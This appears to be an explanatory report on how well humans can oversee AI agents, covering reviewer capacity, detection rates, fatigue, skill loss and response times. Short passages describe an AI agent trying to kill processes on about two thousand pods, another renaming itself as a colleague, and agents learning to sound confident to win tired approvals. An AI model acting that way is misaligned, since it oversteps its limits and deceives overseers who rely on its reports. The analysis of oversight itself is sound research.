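Suppose a programmer supervises coding agents that each work for 18 minutes and then need 2 minutes of her time. Each agent takes up 2 of every 20 minutes, so she can supervise (18 + 2) / 2 = 10 of them. This is Naito's constraint applied to one person. Ten agents need her 30 times an hour for 2 minutes each, which fills the hour, so the coverage ratio is 1. If she reads their code more carefully and takes 4 minutes each time, she can supervise only five.

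Even ten is optimistic, because each interaction takes longer with more machines. *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) divides the interaction into four parts: working out which robot needs attention, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. In their experience, giving the command was a minor part. If our programmer needs an extra minute to remember what each agent was working on, each interaction takes 3 minutes and the fan-out drops from 10 to 7.

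Neglect time is also easy to overestimate. Olsen and Wood first measured how long simulated robots could run alone, but users left them alone for much less time. Users redirected robots that were heading for a dead end, and often set short tasks because they didn't trust the robots with longer ones. Even if an agent can work alone for two hours, its supervisor may not be free for that long.

A more serious limitation for oversight is that fan-out counts the machines a person can keep productive, which doesn't show whether the person would catch their mistakes. The simplest robot in these papers stops when it meets an obstacle, so neglecting it only wastes time, but an AI that is paying the wrong suppliers may carry on and look busy. Olsen and Goodrich noticed a mild form of this problem, in which a robot can approach its target rapidly while driving into a dead end.

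One could adapt the formula by defining neglect time as the time before an agent can do unacceptable damage. If the payments AI makes one 5,000-euro payment a second and the company will risk no more than 50,000 euros, the neglect time is 10 seconds. If each interaction takes 4 minutes, the fan-out is (10 + 240) / 240, or about 1.04, so a clerk could supervise one such AI and do nothing else.

### What happened when programmers produced more

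Software offers the best field evidence so far, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record most of what they do. A programmer saves each set of changes as a "commit", then usually submits a "pull request", which asks colleagues to review the changes before merging them into the shared code. A "release" is a version of the software packaged for users.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, matching each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, made 180% more commits and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases.

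Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks later in the process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. To see how strong this is, take a single stage in which AI output X and human effort H both start at 1 and count equally (the equal weights are only for illustration):

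output = ((X^−3 + H^−3) / 2)^(−1/3)

Tripling X raises output by 24%, and even an unlimited amount of X raises it by only 26%.

This supports the idea of a human bottleneck, but it doesn't show that the bottleneck is review. Demirer and colleagues infer the bottleneck from a production model, not from reviewers' hours, and the smaller rise in releases could also reflect testing, planning or a habit of releasing once a month. With all the tools, lines of code rose about 17-fold, pull requests 2.5-fold and releases 1.3-fold, so the largest drop in growth comes before anyone requests a review. Lines of code are a crude measure, since an AI may use more of them for the same job, but review could explain only the later drop from 2.5-fold to 1.3-fold.

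*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code review records from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Throughout the period, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but weighting the figures by contributor removes this gap, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it. The paper calls some contributors "fleet operators", which suggests that they run many agents. In early 2024, before such agents were in use, others already reviewed only about 50% of these contributors' pull requests, and the rate later fell below 30%. Over the period, reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of pull request, including those without AI.

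*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, 79% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. This figure doesn't show whether reviewers were overloaded, uninterested or absent. Calculating a coverage ratio would also require data on the reviewers.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company controls its own agents, and in June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2. Developers chose when and how much to use AI, so AI may not have caused the whole increase. The paper's main estimate is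 that AI increased pull requests by a factor of 1.46.

The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. Both forms of the shortfall followed:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
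| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests, but most of the extra reviews were approvals without comments. The median reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled, while reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. A fixed capacity for careful review would produce this pattern, although some silent approvals may follow a careful reading. Pull requests also got longer, from a median of 35 lines to 61. If longer pull requests take more time to review, L rose along with V, and the load per reviewer more than doubled.

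Delays also grew. Among pull requests that received comments, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from first commit to completion before the surge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays fell again, but He and colleagues found that this was because more work bypassed careful human review, not because reviewers became faster.

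A shortage of reviewers therefore doesn't have to limit output. It does if a company insists on full review, because work piles up and fewer changes reach users. But if the company relaxes review, as this one did, output can double while fewer people read the changes. The company measured its success by the number of merged pull requests, which can't show whether fewer people read them.

He and colleagues found no obvious harm from the thinner review. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes ("reverts") declined slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. The merge rate is weak evidence, because lenient reviewers reject little. The reverts are better evidence against the view that the lost reviews had been stopping many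 serious faults that would have surfaced quickly, although the AI reviewers may have caught some of those faults instead. Slower problems, such as a security hole or code that nobody understands well enough to repair, would not show up in these figures for some time.

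## How often reviewers notice a dangerous action

The payments office example assumed that clerks caught nine in ten of the wrong payments they fully checked. If a full check caught only one in ten, the seven clerks needed to check all 600 payments a day would catch, on average, only 0.6 of the six wrong ones. The two clerks in the original example caught 1.62, although they read fewer than a third of the payments. The value of review therefore depends heavily on the **detection rate**, the share of harmful actions reaching a reviewer that the reviewer stops.

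To measure how often reviewers notice a dangerous action, a company has to know which actions were dangerous, as well as how many were approved. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading. That may well be right, but the figure alone doesn't establish it. If one payment in a hundred is wrong, a clerk who never makes a mistake will approve 99% of payments, while a clerk who reads nothing and rejects 3% at random will approve 97% and stop only 3% of the wrong ones.

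### Why people approve what they should stop

People sometimes approve harmful actions because of the throughput and comprehension limits, but they also do so when they have the time and knowledge to stop them.

**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. A clerk may notice that the bank details on an invoice differ from those on the order, but the AI has marked the payment as verified, so she assumes that the supplier has changed banks. **Approval fatigue** is the decline in attention that follows repeated requests for approval. After approving 150 payments without finding a problem, the same clerk may stop comparing the bank details and miss a mismatch she would have noticed that morning.

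A clerk with automation bias may read everything, while a tired clerk may not read even if they distrust the AI. The two are hard to tell apart from outside because both approve the payment. A reliable AI encourages both problems, since each correct payment gives the clerk more reason to trust the next one and less reason to read it. Some of this trust is reasonable, because if the AI is right 99 times in 100, a clerk who disagrees with it may well be the one who is wrong.

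### Errors that hardly ever occur

A clerk may also miss a wrong payment because wrong payments are rare. Psychologists have studied this mainly through visual search, in which people look at a display and report whether it contains a target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an experiment with simulated airport baggage. When the researchers cut the share of trials with a target from 50% to 1%, the participants' miss rate rose fourfold.

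Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons between rare and more common targets from 29 publications. They found little sign that people become worse at telling targets from other objects when targets are rare. The average change was 0.13 standard deviations, and its 95% interval included zero. But the amount of evidence people wanted before they reported a target shifted by 1.8 standard deviations.

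A clerk can miss many more errors in this way without getting worse at telling wrong payments from correct ones. Suppose that in a month when half of all payments are wrong, she stops 90% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. In signal detection theory, the standard model of such decisions, each payment looks more or less suspicious to her, and she stops it if her suspicion passes a threshold. If she raises her threshold until she misses 35% of the wrong payments, she will stop only about 1.5% of the correct ones, assuming that suspicion is normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds.

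If the AI improves until only 10 payments in 1,000 are wrong, a clerk who keeps her old threshold would miss one of them and hold up 99 correct payments. With the higher threshold, she would miss 3.5 on average and hold up about 15. She would make far fewer mistakes in total, and fewer suppliers would complain. But each wrong payment she misses costs the company 5,000 euros, so the higher threshold leaves the company worse off unless holding up a correct payment costs it more than about 150 euros. A clerk who tries to make as few mistakes as possible will therefore let through errors that her employer would want her to catch.

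Experts make these errors too. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers during this routine work than when six of them later read the same 100 cases as a single set, half of which showed cancer. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites this work for miss rates as high as 30% among radiologists. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists airport screeners and drivers among the others who have trouble with rare targets.

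Adding a second reviewer may not prevent rare dangerous actions from being missed. *Individual differences* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. The only attempt that worked interrupted the search with short bursts in which targets were common and participants learned whether they had answered correctly, but it also led people to report more targets that weren't there.

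The laboratory figures may overstate the problem for someone who reviews an AI's actions. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when participants learned after every trial whether they had been right. A payments clerk rarely gets that feedback. Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, possibly because striking results are more likely to be published. But the effect doesn't depend entirely on feedback. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), the 60 participants received no feedback, and those who were shown a target in 10% of trials still missed a larger share of targets than those who were shown one in half.

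Dewis and colleagues also asked participants at intervals whether their minds had wandered, and in most of their analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the effect. If that is right, the clerk may have stopped looking for evidence rather than started demanding more of it. But the participants were searching for a letter T among Ls, while someone supervising an agent has to read a command and work out what it would do, so applying these results to agents is an inference, though a fairly natural one.

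### One dangerous command among ordinary requests

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on how people review an agent's permission requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew that it was an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the request did not run the dangerous command.

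The testers stopped the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic also put the same commands to its **automated reviewer**, a program that allows or blocks actions in place of a person. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the program blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people stopped only 6 that the program had allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

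| | Program blocked it | Program allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the testers or the program could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 937 + 6 = 943, or 89.6%, which is 0.6 percentage points more than the program alone. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have stopped 13.6% of the 116 commands that the program allowed, or about 16. They stopped 6, so the commands that the program missed were probably harder for people to catch too. A real arrangement of this kind might stop fewer than 943, because a person who knows that a program has already checked a command may look at it less carefully.

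Detection also fell as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the program's rate stayed level. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but so could the rarity of danger, since a tester who has seen 50 harmless requests has good reason to expect another. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random. If testers who clicked faster saw more requests before the dangerous one, the late figure partly reflects their carelessness rather than fatigue.

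Fatigue during the session can't explain most of the failures, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have already had a habit of clicking to approve, trusted the agent, or failed to understand the command. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, which would need different remedies. A rest might help a tired reviewer, but not one who doesn't understand the command.

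### How far the 13.6% applies elsewhere

Anthropic ran this study on its own product and published it to support making the automated reviewer the default, so an independent repeat would be valuable. With this many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The test conditions matter more. The testers worked in an unfamiliar environment, where it is harder to know which files and systems are important. They also had nothing of their own at stake, so they had less reason to pay attention than a programmer whose own work is about to be lost.

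Both conditions probably lowered the detection rate, but others may have raised it. People tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a dangerous command in real work may look routine. It is hard to say which influences were stronger, so 13.6% is a poor estimate for any particular workplace. The result does show that a person can be present, read English, have the power to refuse, and still approve something plainly harmful most of the time.

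The comparison is also incomplete because Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either the reviewers or the program. A program that blocked every command would have scored 100% despite being useless. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's post, Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming actions but points out that the program would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

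Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using an AI model to grade how harmful the agent's actions were. Among the flagged sessions in which people approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. This makes it less likely that the experiment's result comes only from its artificial setting. But users chose how actions were reviewed, and those who approve by hand may do so because their work is riskier, which would produce a difference even if they reviewed well.

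Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions when these would make high-stakes changes to live systems. This can be consistent with the experiment's results, because someone who checks one important change to a system she knows is in a much better position than a tester facing the fiftieth request of a session. The experiment didn't measure the size of this advantage.

### How developers say they check an agent's work

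*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews of about an hour each with 17 developers who use software agents in their jobs. Most had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 used agents daily. They said they seldom watched an agent at work, and most never actively looked at its reasoning. This was partly because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so it was easier to wait and examine the result.

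When they did examine the result, they used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and reviewed the plan.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, or the agent's own summary of its changes, for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when the subject was new to them.

Each of these shortcuts saves time by replacing the question the developer needs to answer with something easier. A good plan doesn't help if the agent departed from it. Tests catch only the faults somebody thought to test for, and several of the developers said that this shortcut is only as good as the tests. The equivalent in the payments office would be a clerk who approves a payment because the AI wrote in its note that the payment matches the order.

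The last shortcut is the closest to automation bias, and it shows most clearly why an approval is poor evidence of understanding. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." A record of this review would show that a conscientious person read everything, but not whether they could have recognised a mistake. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed, which is reasonable only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

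Not everyone reviewed like this. One participant read and approved every line, explaining that colleagues rely on developers to know exactly how their code works. Others reviewed important existing software strictly but let agents "run wild" on a prototype, which seems a sensible way to use limited attention. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. Developers have a great deal of code to read, and each correction they request means another review because the agent may change other parts as well.

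The 17 people interviewed in July and August 2025 were describing their own habits, and 12 of them worked at the same company as the researchers. The study didn't measure how many mistakes the shortcuts let through, so it doesn't show whether developers who skim miss more of what matters than those who read every line. The interviews do suggest why even fresh reviewers might approve a dangerous command, since people who rely on the end result have little reason to study each step towards it.

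### Whether more review can make things worse

If every review leaves less attention for the next, a company could let more harm through by asking its reviewers to approve more. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulated reviewer who tires. The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points with each review, until it reaches 20%:

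r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r is the reviewer's reliability and ℓ is the number of reviews so far. With C = 25, the reviewer is certain to catch a dangerous action at the 25th review, has a 60% chance at the 45th, and has a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might take. Simple rules and an AI model give each action a risk score from 0 to 100. The system refers an action to the reviewer if its score reaches a chosen threshold, and otherwise lets it go ahead. Dangerous actions can therefore pass because the system never referred them or because the reviewer was too tired to notice. Lowering the threshold reduces the first problem and worsens the second:

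| Reviews before the reviewer tires (C) | Best share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions that pass at that share | Dangerous actions that pass if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With C = 25, referring everything lets 57% of the dangerous actions pass, and referring about two-thirds lets 42% pass. Referring fewer actions can catch more dangerous ones because safe actions also use up the reviewer's attention. If a wrong payment is 20th in the clerk's queue, she is sure to catch it. If the system also refers 20 correct payments that come before it, the wrong one becomes 40th, and she has a 30% chance of missing it. In this model, referring one more dangerous action always reduces the expected number of dangerous actions that pass, even though it tires the reviewer, while referring one more safe action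 never reduces that number and often increases it. The best threshold therefore depends on how well the risk scores separate dangerous actions from safe ones. In Turan's test, they separated them so poorly that the system could refer every dangerous action only by referring practically all the safe ones too.

These results come from a simulation, and Turan assumed the fatigue curve without fitting it to real people. A reviewer whose reliability falls with every extra request will obviously do worse with enough requests. The simulation estimates how much worse, but only for the chosen numbers. The fall from 100% to 20% over 40 reviews is proportionally similar to the drop in Anthropic's experiment, where detection fell by about 70% between the early requests and those after the 50th. But Turan's fresh reviewer is perfect, while Anthropic's testers stopped about 17% at best. The simulated reviewer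 also never recovers from fatigue, even after a break.

The mix of actions is also unusual. Turan counts 83 of the 125 as dangerous because they needed either a person's approval or an outright block. In the payments office, only one payment in a hundred is wrong, so nearly all the payments a clerk reviews are safe, and checking them uses up attention without catching an error. That would strengthen the case for referring fewer payments to clerks, provided the risk scores could identify the wrong ones.

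Even the number 83 is disputable because Turan alone decided which actions were dangerous. When an AI model rated the same actions while playing three different reviewers, the cautious one called 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Real people might disagree more or less. A detection rate always depends on who decides what the reviewer should have stopped. This matters little for a payment to the wrong account, which almost everyone would want stopped, but a good deal for installing an unfamiliar software package, which one company forbids and another considers routine.

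### Skills that people stop using

A clerk who has forgotten how to check an invoice won't recover that skill with a night's rest, as a tired clerk would recover from fatigue. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. She pointed out that physical skills deteriorate without use, and that people retrieve knowledge less easily when they seldom need it. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a computer may therefore have become an inexperienced one. Yet the operator has to take over when the process is behaving strangely, which calls for more skill than usual.

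The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to step in suddenly must decide without this preparation. Similarly, a clerk who has checked every invoice from a supplier for a year knows that it never bills twice in a month, but a clerk who sees only the one invoice that the AI refers to her has to look that up, and she may not think to do so.

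Citing earlier experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a source of information where very little happens for more than about half an hour. That applies most directly to someone who watches an AI act on its own. A reviewer at an approval gate has something to do every few seconds, but that may not keep them attentive. Pressing an approval button requires even less attention than writing down readings, which plants sometimes made operators do to keep them alert, and Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

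Her most basic objection was that companies install a computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, then ask the operator to check its decisions. If the computer considers more factors than a person can follow in the time available, the person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". That description is too strong for the payments AI, because a clerk can compare an account number with an order regardless of how the AI arrived at the number. It applies better when the AI does something the reviewer couldn't have done, as with the developer who approved code in an unfamiliar language.

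*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, summarizing it as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who let an agent do the work get less practice in gathering evidence and questioning conclusions, so they gradually become worse at judging what the agent does. The paper also describes how this decline could reinforce itself. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, agents may learn to sound confident and to present plans that are easy to skim.

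Little of the evidence for this claim comes from people who oversee agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite decades of research into automation, an observational study of the risk that doctors lose skill after using AI in colonoscopies, and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. For agents, they rely mostly on users' own reports of boredom and inattention and on interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, including Passi. None of this work follows the same reviewers through months of using agents and measures how many dangerous actions they stop. The drop in Anthropic's experiment isn't evidence of skill loss either, because it occurred within one session, which is too short a time to lose a professional skill.

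Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust. The first reply gives good reason to expect that supervising an agent is harder than using a search engine, but it doesn't show that people get worse at supervising agents, and they might even improve with practice.

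How much reviewing skill a person loses probably depends on which work they give up. If the payments AI fills in the forms and the clerks still compare every invoice with its order, they keep practising the skill that review requires and lose only some typing speed. A programmer who stops writing code is at greater risk, because people learn to read code largely by writing it. The risk is greater still for a newcomer who never learned the job without an agent. Bainbridge had the same worry in 1983 about industrial plants, where the first people to monitor the computers were former manual operators and relied on skills that the next generation would not have.

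A company can plant errors to check whether its own reviewers are getting worse at catching them, a method Mitchell and colleagues propose. The payments office could slip 20 wrong payments a month into the queue, make sure the bank never sends them, and count how many the clerks stop. A fall from 14 in January to 9 in June would be a warning, although with so few payments the difference could easily be chance. Planting more would give a clearer answer, but the clerks might look harder than they normally do if wrong payments became more common. Evans and colleagues faced the same problem with their mammograms, so they spread 50 cancers over nine months to keep the radiologists from expecting them.

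## What changes when AI acts on software and machines directly

Planted errors test clerks who stand between the AI and the bank. Under direct actuation there are no such clerks, so their speed no longer limits how many payments go out in an hour. People's speed still affects how long the wrong payments continue, because somebody has to notice the problem, decide what to do and cut off the AI's access. The **response time** includes all of these steps and runs from the start of the harmful action to its end.

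A rough estimate of the damage is:

loss before the stop = the smaller of (reach) and (harm per hour × response time)

Suppose the AI sends 200 wrong payments of 5,000 euros every hour, and the company finds and stops the problem after 4 hours. The company has lost 4 million euros. If clerks had sent the same wrong payments at 30 an hour, it would have lost 600,000 euros in the same 4 hours. The two cases differ only in the number of actions per hour, k in the earlier formula k × q × h.

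When the response is slow enough, the AI's reach limits the loss. If the account holds 2.5 million euros and the bank allows no overdraft, the AI empties it after two and a half hours. Stopping it after 3 hours instead of 4 would then save nothing, while stopping it after 1 hour would save 1.5 million. A company that responds very slowly can therefore become much faster and still lose the same amount.

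Some harm may also continue after the stop, and the company may recover some of the money. Suppose the account held enough for the full 4 million to go out, and the AI had also scheduled 60 more wrong payments for that evening. If nobody cancels them, the company loses another 300,000. If the bank then recovers 1.5 million, the final loss is 2.8 million. The manager can work out the 4 million the same afternoon, but she may wait weeks to learn how much the bank can recover.

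The comparison with the clerks assumes that the company takes 4 hours to respond either way, which may not be true. A clerk who types in every payment might spot a pattern in the first hour. But people may also notice many errors sooner than a few. Suppose the bank telephones the office after 40 suspicious payments. The AI sends that many in 12 minutes and the clerks in 80, and the company has lost 200,000 euros in both cases. If the manager then needs half an hour to decide and stop the payments, the AI sends 100 more and the clerks send 15, so the total losses are 700,000 and 275,000 euros. The AI's speed costs less here than in the first example because the bank calls sooner when the errors happen faster. But many errors don't prompt an early warning. For example, a supplier that hasn't received its money may wait a month before complaining.

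Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control, and they admit that there is no agreed measure of either. Harm per hour and response time at least have units, so a company can estimate them for a particular system.

### Whether people can step in soon enough

Williams and Yampolskiy turn their four conditions for timely intervention into ratings that an organisation can fill in before anything goes wrong. The last column applies them to the payments AI, with scores that are only illustrative:

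| Condition | Rating | Payments AI |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the output takes effect | Order of magnitude (seconds, minutes, hours) | Seconds |
| Observability | 0 (a complete black box) to 5 (easy to understand) | 3, because the log shows every payment but no reasons |
| Human attention | Hours a day of monitoring, or the time between checks | One check a day |
| Ability to correct a problem | 0 (impossible) to 5 (trivial) | 4, if the clerks can take over |

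A delay gives people time to catch an error before it takes effect. If the bank sends the day's payments at five o'clock, an error that a clerk notices and cancels at noon costs nothing. Observability and attention both affect how quickly people notice an error, and neither makes up for the other. If somebody reads a perfectly clear log only once a week, an error can run for a week. The fourth condition determines how long stopping takes. Williams and Yampolskiy don't list deciding as a separate condition, but a manager who isn't sure whether she may halt all payments at the end of the month could spend longer deciding than noticing the error or stopping the payments.

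Williams and Yampolskiy rate correction as easy when operators can switch the AI off without disrupting the rest of the system, or when a backup can quickly take over. They rate it as hard when the work has to continue and nothing else can do it. The rating can change even if the off-switch stays the same. While the office has 180 payments a day, the two clerks can take over the next morning. If the AI has been making 2,000 a day for a year, the clerks can handle only 9% of them, and the manager will hesitate to switch it off. Williams and Yampolskiy therefore recommend a backup that doesn't use AI wherever correction is hard and the system can't go offline.

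Their contrast between an assembly line and automated share trading shows how much the first two conditions matter. On the line, stages are at least a few seconds apart, and an operator can see a fault before it causes an accident. A trading system can go from apparently normal to catastrophic before anyone realises something is wrong. If the delay is very short and observability or attention is poor, they recommend adding a component or procedure to oversee the AI, unless the AI's effects are trivial.

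Williams and Yampolskiy also estimate the maximum damage separately for each thing the AI can affect. For instance, they put the robot vacuum cleaner's effect on the cleanliness of the floor at $0 and estimate the damage from its movements separately. The payments AI might have access to a bank account, an email account and the database of suppliers. An attacker who controlled only the database couldn't send any money, so the maximum damage seems to be a day's work restoring the records. But if she replaced a supplier's account number with her own, the company would pay her the next time it paid that supplier. Williams and Yampolskiy rate such connections separately, as coupling. A company that only adds up the damage from each system may therefore set the reach too low.

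### Undoing what software has done

A single software command can apply to thousands of files or machines. In an internal incident that Anthropic describes, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computer cluster runs programs. It also queued deletions that would have disrupted training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. The company's automated reviewer flagged the commands before they ran.

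Digital files are easy to copy, which also helps with recovery. If the AI deletes a file and the company has a backup, an engineer can restore it in seconds. She can't take back an email that a customer has read or a password that the AI has published.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state doesn't necessarily help. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. Returning the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the error was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

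Restoration can add to the harm. Suppose the payments AI pays 50 invoices after nine o'clock, and an engineer then returns it to its nine o'clock state. The suppliers still have the money, but the AI no longer has a record of paying them, so it may pay them again. Conventional software prevents this by attaching a key to each request and rejecting a second request with the same key. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent writes its request afresh each time, so the wording may change and the new key may not match one derived from the first version.

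The main example is an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to another colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. In 22 minutes it changed only two things outside itself, the account name and the other colleague's inbox, and restoring the agent would not have reversed either change.

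Noticing an error may also take so long because errors tend to occur early and show their effects late. In the 95 runs, the typical error entered when the run was 18% complete, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In a one-hour run with that gap, a supervisor who waited for the visible failure would be 40 minutes late. She might catch the error sooner by reading the log during the run, since in 72% of the runs something in the log contradicted the mistake before the run failed. The agents did nothing about the contradiction in 88% of those cases. However, a Claude model did all the annotation, and most of the runs were attempts to answer questions, which change little in the outside world. Restoring the agent would probably be sufficient less often for agents that handle payments or customer records.

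### How quickly a tank fills

An AI can send the command to open a valve as quickly as it can send a payment, but the liquid still has to come through the pipe. Suppose a tank has 1,000 cubic metres free and the AI lets in 500 cubic metres an hour more than flows out:

time until it overflows = free volume / (inflow − outflow) = 1,000 / 500 = 2 hours

Nothing spills during those two hours, so the loss here depends only on how much longer than two hours the response takes. With wrong payments, the company starts losing money at once.

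The two hours begin when the valve opens, which may be long before anyone notices. If an alarm sounds when 250 cubic metres are left, an hour and a half has already gone. An operator who then needs 40 minutes to reach the valve and close it by hand is 10 minutes late, and about 83 cubic metres spill. Moving the alarm to 400 cubic metres would give her 48 minutes, which is enough.

She would also need to know how fast the tank could fill in the worst case. If the inlet pipe can carry 800 cubic metres an hour and the AI can also close the outlet, the tank could overflow in 75 minutes. No AI, however capable, could fill it faster through that pipe. Software seldom has such a clear physical limit, though the bank's computers can process only a limited number of payments a second.

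Physical slowness gives less protection when one AI controls many machines. It could open the valves on 20 such tanks almost at once. If two operators each need 15 minutes per tank, they can close 16 valves in two hours, and the last four tanks overflow. Some physical processes, such as a robot arm swinging towards somebody, leave people too little time to intervene. Williams and Yampolskiy note that welding robots have simple control systems but several layers of protection, because the robots could badly injure an operator.

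Physical damage is often harder to undo than damage done in software. If a tank of chemicals overflows into a river, nobody can pump it all back. As a rough rule, people have more time to act before physical damage occurs and fewer remedies afterwards. There are many exceptions. A leaked secret is as permanent as most spills, and clean water overflowing from a tank may do no harm.

Operators can rely on those two hours only if their information is correct. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and others, lists process models that drift over time and bypasses of safety processes among the risks. If sediment has taken up 300 cubic metres of the tank since engineers built the model, the operators have 84 minutes, but their screens still show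 two hours. If the AI can also switch off the high-level alarm, they may not find out until the tank overflows.

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) proposes that AI agents should coordinate data centres, optical networks and energy systems in a closed loop. Sensors report the state of the equipment, agents decide what to change, and a simulation called a digital twin tests the change before other software carries it out. The test could catch a bad decision about the tank much faster than an operator could, but it wouldn't catch this one if the simulation also left out the sediment.

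### Why companies let AI act anyway

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern argues that AI systems that only advise will lose out to systems that act. The economic part of his argument rests on Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one step of a process helps less as the other steps take up more of the total time. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, even an infinitely fast algorithm could at most double the firm's speed.

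The faster the AI becomes, the more a company gains by removing the person who checks its work. If an AI needs 4 minutes to prepare a payment and a clerk needs another 4 to check it, removing the clerk makes each payment twice as fast. If the AI needs only 1 second, removing her makes it 241 times as fast.

Gwern adds that people may stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, they once contributed a great deal by choosing among the computer's suggested moves. From around 2007, he writes, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. He also points to airline accidents, most of which he attributes to human error, but this is weaker evidence because a count of accidents leaves out the ones that pilots prevented.

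He also argues that systems which act will be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to learn from and which experiments to run. This matters less to the payments office, because the manager can use the same model whether or not she keeps her clerks.

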